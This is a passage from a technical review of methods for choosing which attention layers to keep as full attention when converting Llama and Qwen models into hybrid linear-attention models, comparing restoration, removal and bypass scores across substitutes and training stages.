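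Restoring a layer resembles denoising, but it is a harder test. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer turns the combination into "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its saved activation already includes the effect of the head. A restored layer gets back its old weights but no saved activations, and its input still comes from the converted layers below it. So a late layer that depends on full attention in earlier layers could pass a denoising test and still have a restoration score of zero.

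Denoising also needs a baseline that fails at the task. Heimersheim and Nanda cite Zhang and Nanda (2023), who found that when the prompt is corrupted with slightly weaker random noise than usual, the model can still recover the right completion. Similarly, a substitute that does a layer's job well lowers that layer's restoration score, because restoring the original layer adds little.

In a 2025 follow-up, *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues used the asymmetry to sort connections by gate type. They added a third type, the ADDER gate, whose inputs contribute independently. Noising finds all the inputs of AND and ADDER gates, and denoising finds all the inputs of OR and ADDER gates. A connection found only by noising therefore belongs to an AND gate, one found only by denoising to an OR gate, and one found by both to an ADDER gate. The sorting works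 only if the two searches keep about the same number of connections. Otherwise, some ADDER connections end up in the wrong group.

The test used GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model has to retrieve "Mary" from the context. Removing one input of an OR gate changed the output little, while removing one input of an AND gate did about as much damage as removing two. OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, while AND gates typically joined components with different functions. If whole layers behave similarly, a high restoration score with a low removal score would suggest that other layers can do the same job, and a low restoration score with a high removal score would suggest that the layer only works together with others. Nobody has checked this for the layers of a converted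 model, and a layer contains many heads that may fall into different groups.

A ranking is therefore not enough to show that a layer performs retrieval. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, strong evidence for a circuit combines four results: patching restores the behaviour, ablation (disabling the components) destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. Restoration scores are at best a rough version of the first of these.

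### How the remaining layers compensate

Another problem with removal scores is that removing a layer changes how the rest of the model behaves. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled one attention layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model while it completed factual statements. In one example, disabling layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. Late feed-forward layers, which normally suppress the leading answer, also suppressed it less. In the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the disabled layer's contribution.

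In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same kind of compensation after disabling single heads in several model families, on ordinary text. It was incomplete and varied enormously from token to token. Possibly 30% of it came from the model's final rescaling step. Removing a head's output shortens the token's vector, and the rescaling then amplifies what is left. Some apparent repair may be only this kind of side effect, since such disruptions never occur in training.

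Removing components one at a time can be badly misleading when a model has backups. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) went back to GPT-2 small and the sentence about Mary and John. Three heads do most of the copying of "Mary" to the output. Disabling all three lowers the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28 logits (the raw scores from which the model computes probabilities), from 2.57, because eight backup heads take over. Disabling the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

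Gong and colleagues also proved that a perfectly dormant backup can get the same score as an irrelevant component under any method that tests components one at a time in the intact model. They therefore measure each head's effect with the three main heads present and again with them removed, then rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking scored 0.94 at identifying the known backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. Converting the full network also removes a layer's partners, but it removes all of them at once, including those the layer needs.

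Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups switch on at all. They studied four models judging whether statements are true, and weakened the signal from one or two key neurons by degrees instead of deleting it. If $\lambda$ is the strength of that signal, with 1 for the intact model and 0 for no signal, then a downstream component's contribution to the verdict follows a straight line,

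$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

This held for 68 of the 81 downstream components Ahmad and colleagues tested, and in 52 of them $\gamma$ was negative, so the contribution rises steadily as the signal weakens. The contribution of a backup that switched on would stay flat at first and then rise. They call these components counterweights because many already work against the verdict in the intact model.

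A low removal score doesn't by itself show that another layer can back up the removed one. Suppose a layer adds 1.0 to the right answer and a later layer, reacting to it, subtracts 0.7. Removing the first layer also removes the reaction, so the right answer loses only 0.3, even though no other layer can do the first one's job.

The amount of compensation also changes with model size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) disabled retrieval heads in six Pythia models, a family trained on the same data in the same order, again using sentences like the one about Mary and John. When they removed a direct contribution of 0.5 logits from each model, the 410-million-parameter model compensated fully and its margin ended slightly above normal. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the margin fell by 0.38 logits.

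Much of the difference came from heads that normally lower the answer's logit. They subtract 1.1 logits in the small model and only 0.2 in the large one, so the large model has less suppression to lift. In a separate test with a larger removal, the output fell by a little over half of the lost contribution at 2.8 billion parameters, close to the size of the models for which Li and colleagues published rankings. A removal score measured at that size could be far too low for a layer that the model uses. However, the tests used short, artificial sentences, and whole layers may behave differently from selected heads.

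Compensation can change the ranking because it apparently doesn't shrink every layer's score by the same fraction. McGrath and colleagues found it strongest in the middle layers, and Rushing and Nanda noted anecdotally that removing induction heads doesn't seem to trigger it. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it, which makes them important for recall. A removal ranking may therefore underrate middle layers and treat different kinds of recall heads differently.

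### The two rankings for Llama and Qwen

Li and colleagues ranked the layers of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B both ways, with GDN as the substitute, KL divergence as the loss, and retraining before each measurement. It is not entirely clear from their description of the removal method whether they converted each layer separately or one after another. If they converted them one after another, later scores would come from partly converted networks. But they use the same wording for their restoration method, which does treat layers separately, so the removal method probably does too.

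In Llama the two rankings are almost unrelated. Their rank correlation is 0.10, where 1 means identical orders and around 0 means unrelated ones. Of the 28 layers, layers 0 and 1 rank first and second by removal but 26th and 25th by restoration. Leaving them out raises the correlation to 0.34. Layers 2, 5, 12 and 13 are in the top seven of both rankings. The other three are 8, 14 and 15 by restoration, and 0, 1 and 10 by removal. A hybrid with the top seven from restoration scores 0.754 on RULER. One with the top seven from removal scores 0.495, not much above the 0.461 for evenly spaced layers.

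Li and colleagues also averaged the two rankings, which lets us see which layers account for the gap. The averaged set has layers 8 and 14 instead of the removal set's 0 and 1, and layer 10 instead of the restoration set's 15.

| Seven full-attention layers in Llama-3.2-3B | RULER | FDA | SWDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal: 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 12, 13 | 0.495 | 0.505 | 0.811 |
| Averaged ranking: 2, 5, 8, 10, 12, 13, 14 | 0.558 | 0.681 | 0.814 |
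| Restoration: 2, 5, 8, 12, 13, 14, 15 | 0.754 | 0.751 | 0.851 |

Replacing layers 0 and 1 with layers 8 and 14 helps somewhat, but most of the gain on RULER comes from replacing layer 10 with layer 15, which ranks fifth by restoration but only 16th by removal. This difference is expected if other layers can compensate for the loss of layer 15 when they have full attention. A hybrid with seven full-attention layers has few that can compensate. The ranks alone can't confirm this explanation, because Li and colleagues published only the order of the layers, without the scores that would show whether layer 15's removal score is close to zero.

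The two rankings agree much better in Qwen, with a correlation of 0.67. Seven layers appear in both top nines. The other two are layers 5 and 25 for restoration and layers 0 and 27 for removal. The RULER scores are also close, at 0.863 for restoration and 0.826 for removal.

Qwen's result at the 12.5% budget is weak evidence for averaging the restoration and removal rankings. The averaged ranking scores 0.708, compared with 0.662 for restoration and 0.580 for removal, but the 0.046 gap between averaging and restoration could be noise. Li and colleagues describe this budget as four layers in one place and five in another. With four, the averaged and restoration sets contain the same layers (20, 21, 32 and 33), so the gap would come entirely from variation between training runs. With five, the sets differ in one layer. In Llama, averaging made the results worse.

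Restoration beats removal at all four budgets in both models, so its overall advantage is unlikely to be chance. In Llama the gap on RULER shrinks from 0.26 at the two smallest budgets to 0.10 when half the layers keep full attention, and in Qwen from 0.08 to 0.02. One plausible reason is that a hybrid with a quarter of its layers intact is closer to the fully converted network than to the original model, so restoration tests a layer in roughly the surroundings it will have in the hybrid. That advantage should fade as the budget grows. Part of the narrowing also occurs because every method gets closer to the teacher at larger budgets.

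The removal ranking may also be less precise. With 27 of 28 layers intact and time to retrain, every altered Llama should end up close to its teacher, so the ranking depends on small differences. Restoration compares networks that are all still badly damaged, and the differences between them are probably larger.

Removal can be the better guide. Chen, Thai and colleagues got better hybrids from single-layer swaps in the intact model than from KL-guided selection. But their procedure differs from Li and colleagues' removal ranking in more than the starting point, so it is unclear how much the outcome depends on whether layers are removed or restored and how much on what the researchers measure.

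### Bypass and the first layer

Bypass is the removal test that takes the least compute. The researcher disables a layer's attention, lets its input pass through unchanged, and measures the damage without retraining. This shows whether the model needs any attention at that depth. A hybrid builder puts a substitute in the layer's place, and so wants to know whether the model needs full attention there.

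Li and colleagues computed seven bypass rankings for each model. Five use the drop in accuracy on a synthetic task: looking up a key in a dictionary, adding up the values of several keys, adding them up when the keys are given through chains of aliases, tracking variables, or finding common words. The other two use ordinary text. One is based on the change in the model's final vectors, and the other on the change in its perplexity, the exponential of the next-token loss. The table shows where each ranking puts layer 0 and how well a hybrid does with full attention in the quarter of layers it ranks highest.

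| Ranking | Place of layer 0 in Llama (of 28) | RULER, Llama | Place of layer 0 in Qwen (of 36) | RULER, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restoration, retrained | 26 | 0.754 | 19 | 0.863 |
| Removal, retrained | 1 | 0.495 | 5 | 0.826 |
| Bypass, dictionary lookup | 1 | 0.605 | 2 | 0.754 |
| Bypass, adding values | 1 | 0.590 | 1 | 0.639 |
| Bypass, alias chains | 1 | 0.551 | 1 | 0.716 |
| Bypass, variable tracking | 1 | 0.201 | 1 | 0.478 |
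| Bypass, common words | 1 | 0.358 | 1 | 0.491 |
| Bypass, final vectors | 1 | 0.490 | 1 | 0.442 |
| Bypass, perplexity | 1 | 0.501 | 1 | 0.510 |
| Even spacing | – | 0.461 | – | 0.690 |

Layer 0 comes first in every bypass ranking for Llama and in six of the seven for Qwen. It comes first in the two rankings based on ordinary text as well as in those based on lookup tasks, which suggests that bypassing it damages the model in general, rather than recall specifically, and that lookup accuracy falls as a result.

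Qwen's layer 1 is in the top two of every bypass ranking but last in all six rankings in which Li and colleagues trained a linear layer as the substitute. The model breaks without attention in layer 1, but a linear layer can evidently do whatever is needed there.

*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) reports similar evidence from Qwen3.5-0.8B, which Alibaba trained as a hybrid from the start, with 18 GDN layers and 6 full-attention layers. The researchers removed six random layers in each of five trials. Perplexity rose from 7.6 to 204,370 in the one trial where layer 0 was among those removed, and averaged 350 in the other four. Layer 0 is a GDN layer, so the collapse has nothing to do with full attention. The layer also changes the vectors passing through it about four times as much as a typical layer does, so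 without it, all the later layers receive inputs unlike those they were trained on.

This is a general weakness of bypass. Bypassing a block's attention is the same as setting its output to zero, because the block adds that output to the residual stream. *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on a software library for interpreting reward models, warns that zeroing takes a model outside its normal range by construction. The effect should be largest in the earliest layers, because their errors reach every later layer. Consistent with this, McGrath and colleagues found that disabling early layers in their own model had a large total effect on the answer but almost no direct effect, so nearly all the damage passed through later layers.

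Bypass alone can't explain why layer 0 also comes first in Llama's removal ranking with retraining, where a trained GDN layer replaces it. That ranking uses KL divergence on ordinary web text, so layer 0 may come first for reasons other than recall. The hybrids suggest this too, since the one that kept layers 8 and 14 instead of 0 and 1 had better recall. Layer 0 of Llama may well need full attention for something, but its top rank is misleading when only a few layers can keep full attention.

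Some bypass rankings are still useful. The dictionary-lookup ranking beats evenly spaced layers at the 25% budget in both models, although it uses one place on layer 0 in Llama and two on layers 0 and 1 in Qwen. It also ranks Llama's layer 15, which made a large difference in the comparison above, last of 28. A hybrid can evidently reach 0.605 without layer 15, so the layer isn't indispensable.

### Bypass scored on short tests

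ServiceNow's SLAM Lab used bypass to build *Apriel–H1* (2025), a family of hybrids made from a 15-billion-parameter reasoning model with 50 layers. The lab replaced the layers one at a time with the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, and measured each drop in accuracy on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. It first converted the 25 layers with the smallest drops to Mamba layers.

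Like the commonsense tests, MMLU doesn't measure long-range recall. A layer that matters only for finding a detail 50,000 tokens back could be removed without lowering the MMLU score, so it would be among the first to be cut. The lab's reported benchmarks for the finished hybrids cover mathematics, coding, science questions and instruction following, so they give little indication of how much long-range recall the chosen layers preserved.

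Borobia and colleagues also scored single-layer removals on short questions from MMLU and a school-science test. In Qwen3.5-0.8B they skipped the whole layer, including its feed-forward part, so their scores don't isolate attention. Removing layer 15, which has full attention, did the most damage, followed by layer 0, which has linear attention. In Falcon-H1-0.5B, whose blocks run attention and Mamba-2 side by side, they could switch off one and keep the other. Switching off the first Mamba-2 component caused the largest drop.

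When Borobia and colleagues removed all layers of one kind, the linear layers seemed far more important for predicting text. Perplexity in Qwen3.5 rose to 268,337 without its 18 linear layers and to 625 without its 6 full-attention layers. In Falcon it rose from 5.6 to 295 without Mamba-2 and to 17.7 without attention. Removing a layer eliminates everything it does, including its work on neighbouring words, whereas Qiao and colleagues took away only the distant text. This difference may explain the apparent conflict with Qiao and colleagues' finding that full attention carries the long-range information. Borobia and colleagues acknowledge that they used short prompts, tested no retrieval tasks, and gave the models no recovery training.

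After replacing 25 attention layers with Mamba layers, ServiceNow's lab changed how it ranked the rest. It replaced one remaining attention layer at a time, trained the model for 100 steps, and scored the layer by the final distillation loss. The ranking changed during training because replacing some layers produced a high loss that then fell quickly. The lab repeated the scoring before each later stage, as the number of Mamba layers grew from 25 to 27, 30, 34, 37 and 40.

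These later scores fall between removal and restoration. If $S$ is the set of layers that still have full attention, each score measures $v(S) - v(S \setminus \{l\})$, up to a constant shared by all layers. This is the removal score when $S$ contains all 50 layers, and the restoration score when $S$ contains only layer $l$. Repeating the measurement let the lab test each layer in a network close to the one it was about to build, but every stage required a new round of short training runs.

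## How the substitute layers and the retraining shape the ranking

A layer's restoration score depends on its substitute as well as the surrounding network. The difference $L(\varnothing) - L(\{l\})$ is small when the original layer does little, but also when it does a lot and the substitute does it nearly as well. Layer 1 of Qwen2.5-3B is an example of the second case, because the model needs that layer but GDN can replace it.

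Substitutes also fail in different ways. A sliding-window layer with the original weights gives nearly the original output when the original attends only to tokens inside the window, so restoring full attention mostly brings back access to distant text. A linear-attention layer compresses near and far tokens into the same matrix, so restoring the original can also lower the loss by sharpening local attention, which is unrelated to long-range recall.

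### Layers chosen with GDN and with GLA

Li and colleagues ran their selection separately with GDN and with GLA as the substitute. To compare the chosen layers they used the Jaccard similarity,

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no layer in common. With a quarter of the layers kept, it averaged 0.65 in Llama-3.2-3B and 0.54 in Qwen2.5-3B over the course of the selection runs. Two random sets of these sizes would score about 0.15. The averages correspond to five or six shared layers out of seven in Llama and about six out of nine in Qwen. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since Li and colleagues don't report how far two runs with the same substitute would agree.

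They then built GLA hybrids with the layers chosen using GDN. Surprisingly, these scored higher on RULER than GLA hybrids with layers chosen using GLA.

| Layers chosen with | Substitute in the finished hybrid | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | GDN | 0.754 | 0.863 |
| GDN | GLA | 0.693 | 0.841 |
| GLA | GLA | 0.650 | 0.692 |
| Even spacing | GLA | 0.434 | 0.633 |

In Qwen, replacing GDN with GLA in the finished hybrid's linear layers lowers the score by only 0.022 if the full-attention layers stay the same. Switching to the full-attention layers chosen using GLA lowers it by another 0.149. Most of GLA's apparent weakness at this budget therefore comes from the choice of layers. In Llama the two drops are 0.061 and 0.043, and the second is small enough that it could be variation between training runs. Li and colleagues don't report a GDN hybrid with the layers chosen using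 GLA. That result would show whether the set is a poor choice for other substitutes too.

The problem disappears at larger budgets. When Qwen's budget grows from nine layers to twelve, the hybrid that uses GLA for both selection and substitution rises from 0.692 to 0.878, about the same as GDN's 0.873. The GLA ranking apparently ranks at least one important layer just below the top nine.

Li and colleagues interpret the substitute used in selection as a probe, and conclude that some probes identify which of a given teacher's layers to keep better than others do. On this view, an engineer who wants a GLA hybrid should still use GDN as the substitute when selecting layers.

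### The replication on Qwen3

Lan and colleagues found that results depended more on the substitute in Qwen3-1.7B. As the earlier table shows, KL-guided selection beat even spacing on RULER with GDN but lost by more than ten points with GLA and with Lightning Attention. In Li and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the layers chosen with GLA beat even spacing in both models.

The losses come from the harder tasks. The KL-guided hybrid scores perfectly on a simple single-needle test with any of the three substitutes. On variable tracking, where the model has to follow a chain of assignments through the text, KL-guided layers score 68.1 with GDN, compared with 63.3 for evenly spaced layers. But they score lower than evenly spaced layers with GLA (11.6 versus 20.6) and Lightning (0.2 versus 29.2). On a needle test with several similar needles as decoys, the Lightning hybrid scores 49.6 with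 KL-guided layers and 73.6 with evenly spaced ones.

On other benchmarks, the substitutes rank in the same order, but the damage is smaller. In their June paper, Lan and colleagues averaged accuracy on SQuAD, FDA and SWDE. For the 1.7B model, KL-guided selection was 7.5 points ahead of even spacing with GDN, 2.0 behind with GLA and 3.6 behind with Lightning. For the 0.6B model, it was ahead with all three, and its lead was again largest with GDN. They also found KL-guided selection ahead by 0.2 to 1.8 points in all six combinations of model and substitute on LongBench, a collection of question-answering, summarisation and coding tasks with long inputs.

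The results also depend on details of the substitute beyond the type of linear layer, such as position encoding. When Lan and colleagues changed the position encoding in their Lightning hybrids of the 1.7B model, even spacing's lead on SQuAD, FDA and SWDE grew from 3.6 to 11.9 points.

The ranking also depends on the substitute in Chen and colleagues' method, which swaps one layer of the intact model at a time. When Lan and colleagues ran this method on Qwen3-1.7B, the seven-layer sets it produced for the three substitutes had only layers 3, 6 and 14 in common, whereas the KL-guided sets had five layers in common. The GLA hybrid built from these swaps scored 57.0 on RULER, also below even spacing.

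### Whether each substitute needs different layers

In the full KL-guided rankings, layers 21 and 16 come first and second for both model sizes and all three substitutes. Layers 6 and 11 fall steadily as the substitute gets cruder, from GDN, which corrects old entries, to GLA, which learns what to forget, to Lightning, which forgets at a fixed rate. The last column of the table gives scores for hybrids whose layers Lan and colleagues chose with their June method's successor, which evaluates whole sets of layers together.

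| Model and substitute | KL-guided place of layer 6 (of 28) | KL-guided place of layer 11 (of 28) | RULER, KL-guided | RULER, chosen as a set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GDN | 6 | 10 | 56.9 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GLA | 10 | 16 | 53.3 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Lightning | 15 | 17 | 43.9 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GDN | 5 | 6 | 71.7 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GLA | 8 | 11 | 50.9 | 67.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Lightning | 12 | 17 | 47.6 | 69.4 |

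All six sets behind the last column contain layers 6, 11, 16, 19, 20 and 21, and differ only in the seventh layer. In Qwen3-1.7B with Lightning, replacing the KL-guided set's layers 18, 22 and 24 with layers 6, 11 and 17 raises the RULER score by 22 points. Both hybrids use the same substitute and recovery training, so the choice of layers must account for nearly all of that gain. The gain also makes it unlikely that the poor results noted earlier for KL-guided sets without lower layers were a coincidence.

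These sets also indirectly support Li and colleagues' transfer result. The KL-guided set for Qwen3-1.7B with GDN is 6, 11, 16, 18, 19, 20 and 21. The set that scored 67.3 with GLA differs only in having layer 2 instead of 18, and the set that scored 69.4 with Lightning differs only in having layer 17 instead of 18. Lan and colleagues didn't test the GDN-chosen set with the other substitutes, but it would very likely have done much better than the layers chosen using GLA or Lightning.

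GDN may be the better probe because its fully converted network still has some recall. Without any full attention, Qwen3-1.7B scores 21.9 on RULER with GDN and 9.6 with GLA, compared with 87.7 for the original. Suppose layer 11 prepares information that a higher layer needs to find the right token. Restoring layer 11 helps a little if the higher layer is a GDN layer that can still find some tokens, but if the higher layer finds almost nothing, restoring layer 11 alone has no effect, as in the two-step toy network. Nobody has tested this explanation. Cruder substitutes might also do more damage to ordinary text prediction in the later layers, which would push those layers up the ranking.

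A restoration ranking depends on the substitute layer as well as the original model, so a single ranking is not a list of the original model's "retrieval layers". The original Qwen3-1.7B contains no linear attention, so what layer 11 does there can't depend on whether an engineer later chooses GDN or Lightning, yet that choice moves the layer's rank from 6th to 17th. Six layers do seem worth keeping whichever substitute is used, which suggests that the original network makes certain depths valuable and that restoration detects some of them more reliably than others. This evidence comes from two sizes of one model family. It concerns how well hybrids work and doesn't show that the original model retrieves anything in those six layers.

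### Inputs from altered layers

A restored layer has its original weights, but its inputs have changed. The vectors that reach layer 20 include the outputs of twenty altered blocks, and small errors in them can matter because the softmax exponentiates the attention scores. In the earlier example, one key scored 12 points above 9,999 others and received 94% of the attention. If errors in the queries and keys reduce that lead to 8 points, its share falls to 23%. The layer still ranks the right token first, but most of its output now comes from irrelevant tokens.

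The restored layer's output also has to pass through altered blocks before it affects a prediction. A layer can therefore score low because the blocks below it distort its input too much or because the blocks above it are too damaged to use its output. Early layers receive less distorted inputs, but more altered blocks lie above them, so it isn't obvious whether early or late layers are at a disadvantage. Layer 21 of Qwen3 ranks first with every substitute despite the 21 altered blocks below it, so distorted inputs evidently don't severely lower the scores of all late layers.

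Hidden-state alignment reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. In Lan and colleagues' version, each linear layer learns to imitate the original attention on the teacher's own vectors, so it isn't trained on the errors of the linear layers below, which appear only when all the layers run together. The choice of inputs can strongly affect which layers are selected. When Lan and colleagues computed their own method's scores on the teacher's vectors, all seven full-attention layers were among the last eight of 28.

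### Recall rebuilt during training

The KL stage trains the network from end to end, so it can repair distorted inputs. But it also makes the score harder to interpret, because in Li and colleagues' procedure even the restored layer's query and key weights can change during this stage. By the time they measure its score, the layer may no longer do what it did in the teacher.

The restored layer is also the only one in that network that can read every earlier token directly. Whenever distant text would help a prediction, training favours changes that let this layer retrieve it, even if a different layer did so in the original model. A high score could therefore mean that the layer did much of the original retrieval, or equally that its depth is a good place to rebuild retrieval, with enough blocks below it to determine what to retrieve and enough above it to use the result.

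An engineer could separate these explanations by inserting a full-attention layer with random weights at the same depth and giving the network the same training. If this layer scored nearly as well as the original, the depth would explain most of the score. Li and colleagues report no such control. Freezing the restored layer's attention weights would be a weaker test, because the blocks below could still learn to send it different inputs.

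The size of this effect is unknown. A complete reorganisation seems unlikely, because the restored layer starts with the teacher's weights and 700 million tokens is a small fraction of what such models are originally trained on. But modest changes may be enough for the layer to take over some of the retrieval that other layers used to do.

### Scores taken before the KL stage

Li and colleagues also ranked the layers after the hidden-state stage alone, when only the linear layers had been trained. They ranked them by restoration, by removal, and by the average of the two rankings. The restoration score is the distance that remains between the student's and the teacher's vectors after one original layer is restored. The table gives RULER scores for hybrids that keep a quarter of the original layers.

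| Method | Llama, hidden-state score | Llama, KL score | Qwen, hidden-state score | Qwen, KL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restoration | 0.419 | 0.754 | 0.541 | 0.863 |
| Removal | 0.451 | 0.495 | 0.483 | 0.826 |
| Averaged ranking | 0.423 | 0.558 | 0.493 | 0.821 |

All six hidden-state selections do worse than even spacing, which scores 0.461 in Llama and 0.690 in Qwen. They fail because they choose nearly all their layers from the top of the network. When layers are ranked by restoration, Llama's last four take the first four places, and Qwen's last five take the first five. Two of those Qwen layers, 34 and 35, rank only 29th and 34th by KL score.

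The hidden-state loss probably causes much of this. It sums squared distances at every depth without rescaling them, and vectors in the residual stream usually get longer as each block adds to them, so the same relative error adds more to the loss in a late layer. Errors from earlier layers also accumulate in later ones. Restoring a late layer therefore removes a large term from the sum, whether or not that layer matters for recall.

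The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of longer training, because the KL scores use a different loss and also come after another 600 million tokens, during which the whole network trains. A fairer test would measure KL divergence before and after the KL stage and build a hybrid from each ranking.

### How far training reorders the layers

ServiceNow's lab made part of that comparison in *Apriel–H1* by recording the distillation loss for single Mamba replacements before and after the 100 training steps. The Mamba layer started with copies of the attention layer's query, key, value and output weights, but its other parameters had no counterpart to copy. The loss at step 0 therefore depends partly on how well the copied weights work in an otherwise untrained Mamba layer.

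Retraining can reverse the ranking of two layers. As a hypothetical example, suppose replacing layer 10 gives a loss of 0.9 and replacing layer 20 gives 0.5, but after 100 steps of retraining the losses are 0.2 and 0.4. Before retraining, layer 10 looks like the one to keep. Afterwards, it is the better one to replace, because a Mamba layer can learn its function quickly.

The lab's plot of the two sets of losses shows many such crossings, so the lab used the later losses. The 100 steps are a substantial amount of training, about 105 million tokens at the batch size the lab gives for distillation. The lab didn't build one hybrid from the initial ranking and another from the later one, so its results show that ranks change but not how much better the later ranks are.

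Li and colleagues' rankings settle over a similar amount of training. In Qwen, the best nine-layer set found during the run had appeared by step 850 of the KL stage, after about 112 million tokens. From step 1,500 onwards, 95% of the recomputed sets differed from the final choice by at most one layer. The remaining changes had little effect on the hybrids. Qwen's best set scored 0.866 on RULER, and variants that differed by one layer scored between 0.857 and 0.859. In Llama, the set available at step 1,200 scored 0.697 and the best of the run scored 0.701. Both Llama scores are well below the 0.754 in the main results, and Li and colleagues don't explain the gap, so the two scores are useful only for comparison with each other.

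Early settling saves compute, but it is weaker evidence about mechanism, because a restored layer could take over retrieval from other layers within the first 100 million tokens. The snapshots also come from only one selection run per model. The ranking stops changing as that run continues, but a new run with different data or random starting values might select a somewhat different set of layers.

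### The feed-forward confound

Restoring a layer may also bring back the teacher's feed-forward part along with its attention. During the first distillation, the alignment stage keeps the feed-forward parts frozen, but the KL stage trains them along with everything else, so they have changed by the time restoration begins. Li and colleagues write that the whole block returns to its teacher version, and their algorithm replaces the student's layer with the teacher's. Elsewhere they describe restoring the layer "to softmax", which would require changing only the attention.

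If the whole block returns, the score has two components. Write $A$ for the original attention and $G$ for its GDN substitute, $F$ for the original feed-forward part and $F'$ for the altered one. Before any further training, the fall in loss is

$$L(G,F') - L(A,F) = \big[L(G,F') - L(A,F')\big] + \big[L(A,F') - L(A,F)\big].$$

The first bracket is the value of full attention at that depth. The second is the effect of undoing the changes to the feed-forward part. It can be positive, because restoring $F$ may recover something the first distillation damaged, or negative, because $F'$ has adapted to the altered network and $F$ may work less well there.

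This would be harmless if the second bracket were the same for every layer. If it varies, the method could choose a layer partly for its feed-forward part, which would waste a full-attention slot. The final hybrid starts from the linear layers as they were after the first alignment stage, before any feed-forward part had changed. So it presumably starts with the teacher's feed-forward parts at every depth, whether or not a layer keeps full attention.

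The second round of distillation should shrink this effect, because the feed-forward parts can adapt again. The good RULER scores also make it unlikely that the effect dominates the ranking. One could measure it by restoring only the attention and comparing the result with restoring the whole block, but this would require a second training run for each layer. Li and colleagues don't report this comparison, so some of the smaller differences in their ranking could come from the feed-forward parts.

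### Scoring without training

Tang and colleagues' window method avoids several of these problems because it never changes a weight. The feed-forward parts don't change, the restored layer can't learn a new function, and no score includes the benefit of extra training. If lifting the window in one layer lowers the loss, the layer does this with its original attention weights. Its inputs are still unusual, however, because every other layer has a window while the model processes the prompt.

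Few substitutes can be scored without training. A linear layer has new parameters, so it needs at least an alignment stage before its loss is very informative, as in Yang and colleagues' SMART scores. An engineer can therefore use a training-free score only to plan hybrids whose substitute layers need no training.

Such scores also don't measure how much each substitute layer would recover with training. This omission doesn't matter if the finished hybrid will receive no training, as in Tang and colleagues' case. But if the hybrid will train on hundreds of millions of tokens, relying on scores taken before training may mean keeping a layer whose substitute would have caught up quickly and replacing one whose substitute never will.

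In June, Lan and colleagues froze all the weights while selecting layers, so that training couldn't compensate for a poor choice. In a follow-up paper, they listed the frozen weights among that method's weaknesses, because recovery training can change which layers matter. In the new method, letting the weights adapt during selection changed four of the seven layer choices for Qwen3-1.7B with GDN, and the resulting hybrid had better recall.

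Scores that include some training are probably the better guide for building a trained hybrid. For identifying which layers handled retrieval in the original model, the change between the scores before and after training may be more useful than either score alone. A layer that scores high as soon as it is restored is a better candidate than one whose score rises only after the network has trained around it. Li and colleagues could use their snapshots to find out which layers rose in this way, but they published only the final rankings and summary statistics on how the sets of layers changed.

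## Which loss is measured, and on which text

Restoration scores are averages over many tokens, and few tokens in ordinary text depend on anything far back. Suppose one token in 200 does. Restoring layer A raises the log-probability of each such token by 2 nats (natural-log units), which makes it about seven times as likely, and changes nothing else. The average loss falls by 2/200, or 0.01. Restoring layer B doesn't improve recall, but it raises the log-probability of each of the other 199 tokens by 0.02 nats, which makes them about 2% more likely. The average loss falls by 0.0199, so layer B scores about twice as high as layer A, even though layer A is the one that carries recall.

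A larger test set would reduce the chance variation in layer A's score, to about 0.0001 with a million tokens, but the score would still be half of layer B's.

KL divergence can reduce the problem, because restoring a layer can't improve a token on which the student already matches the teacher. If distillation has brought the 199 local tokens to an average of 0.005 nats from the teacher, restoring a layer can gain at most 0.005 from them, which is less than layer A's 0.01, so layer A ranks first. The dilution therefore depends on how much local error the substitutes leave, as well as on how rare the recall tokens are. This may be one reason KL-guided selection did well with GDN in Qwen3-1.7B and badly with GLA and Lightning, which probably leave more local error. Li and colleagues could check this by reporting KL divergence separately for tokens that need distant text, but they give only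 the ranking from the overall average.

### How many tokens need distant text

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, measured the dependence of each token $x_i$ on distant text by cutting off the context:

$$\mathrm{LSD}(x_i) = \ln P(x_i \mid \text{all earlier tokens}) - \ln P(x_i \mid \text{last } k \text{ tokens}),$$

where $k$ is small, for example 64. They call this the long-short difference. In a collection of US government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens had a difference above 2 nats, and most were below 0.5.

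They also used a retrieval test in which the model has to report the number stored in a named line of a long list. As the prompts grew from 2,000 to 28,000 tokens, perplexity on the number closely tracked accuracy in both models they tried. Perplexity on the other tokens showed almost no relation to accuracy, because most of the answer is a stock phrase that repeats the question, and a model can predict those words without finding the line.

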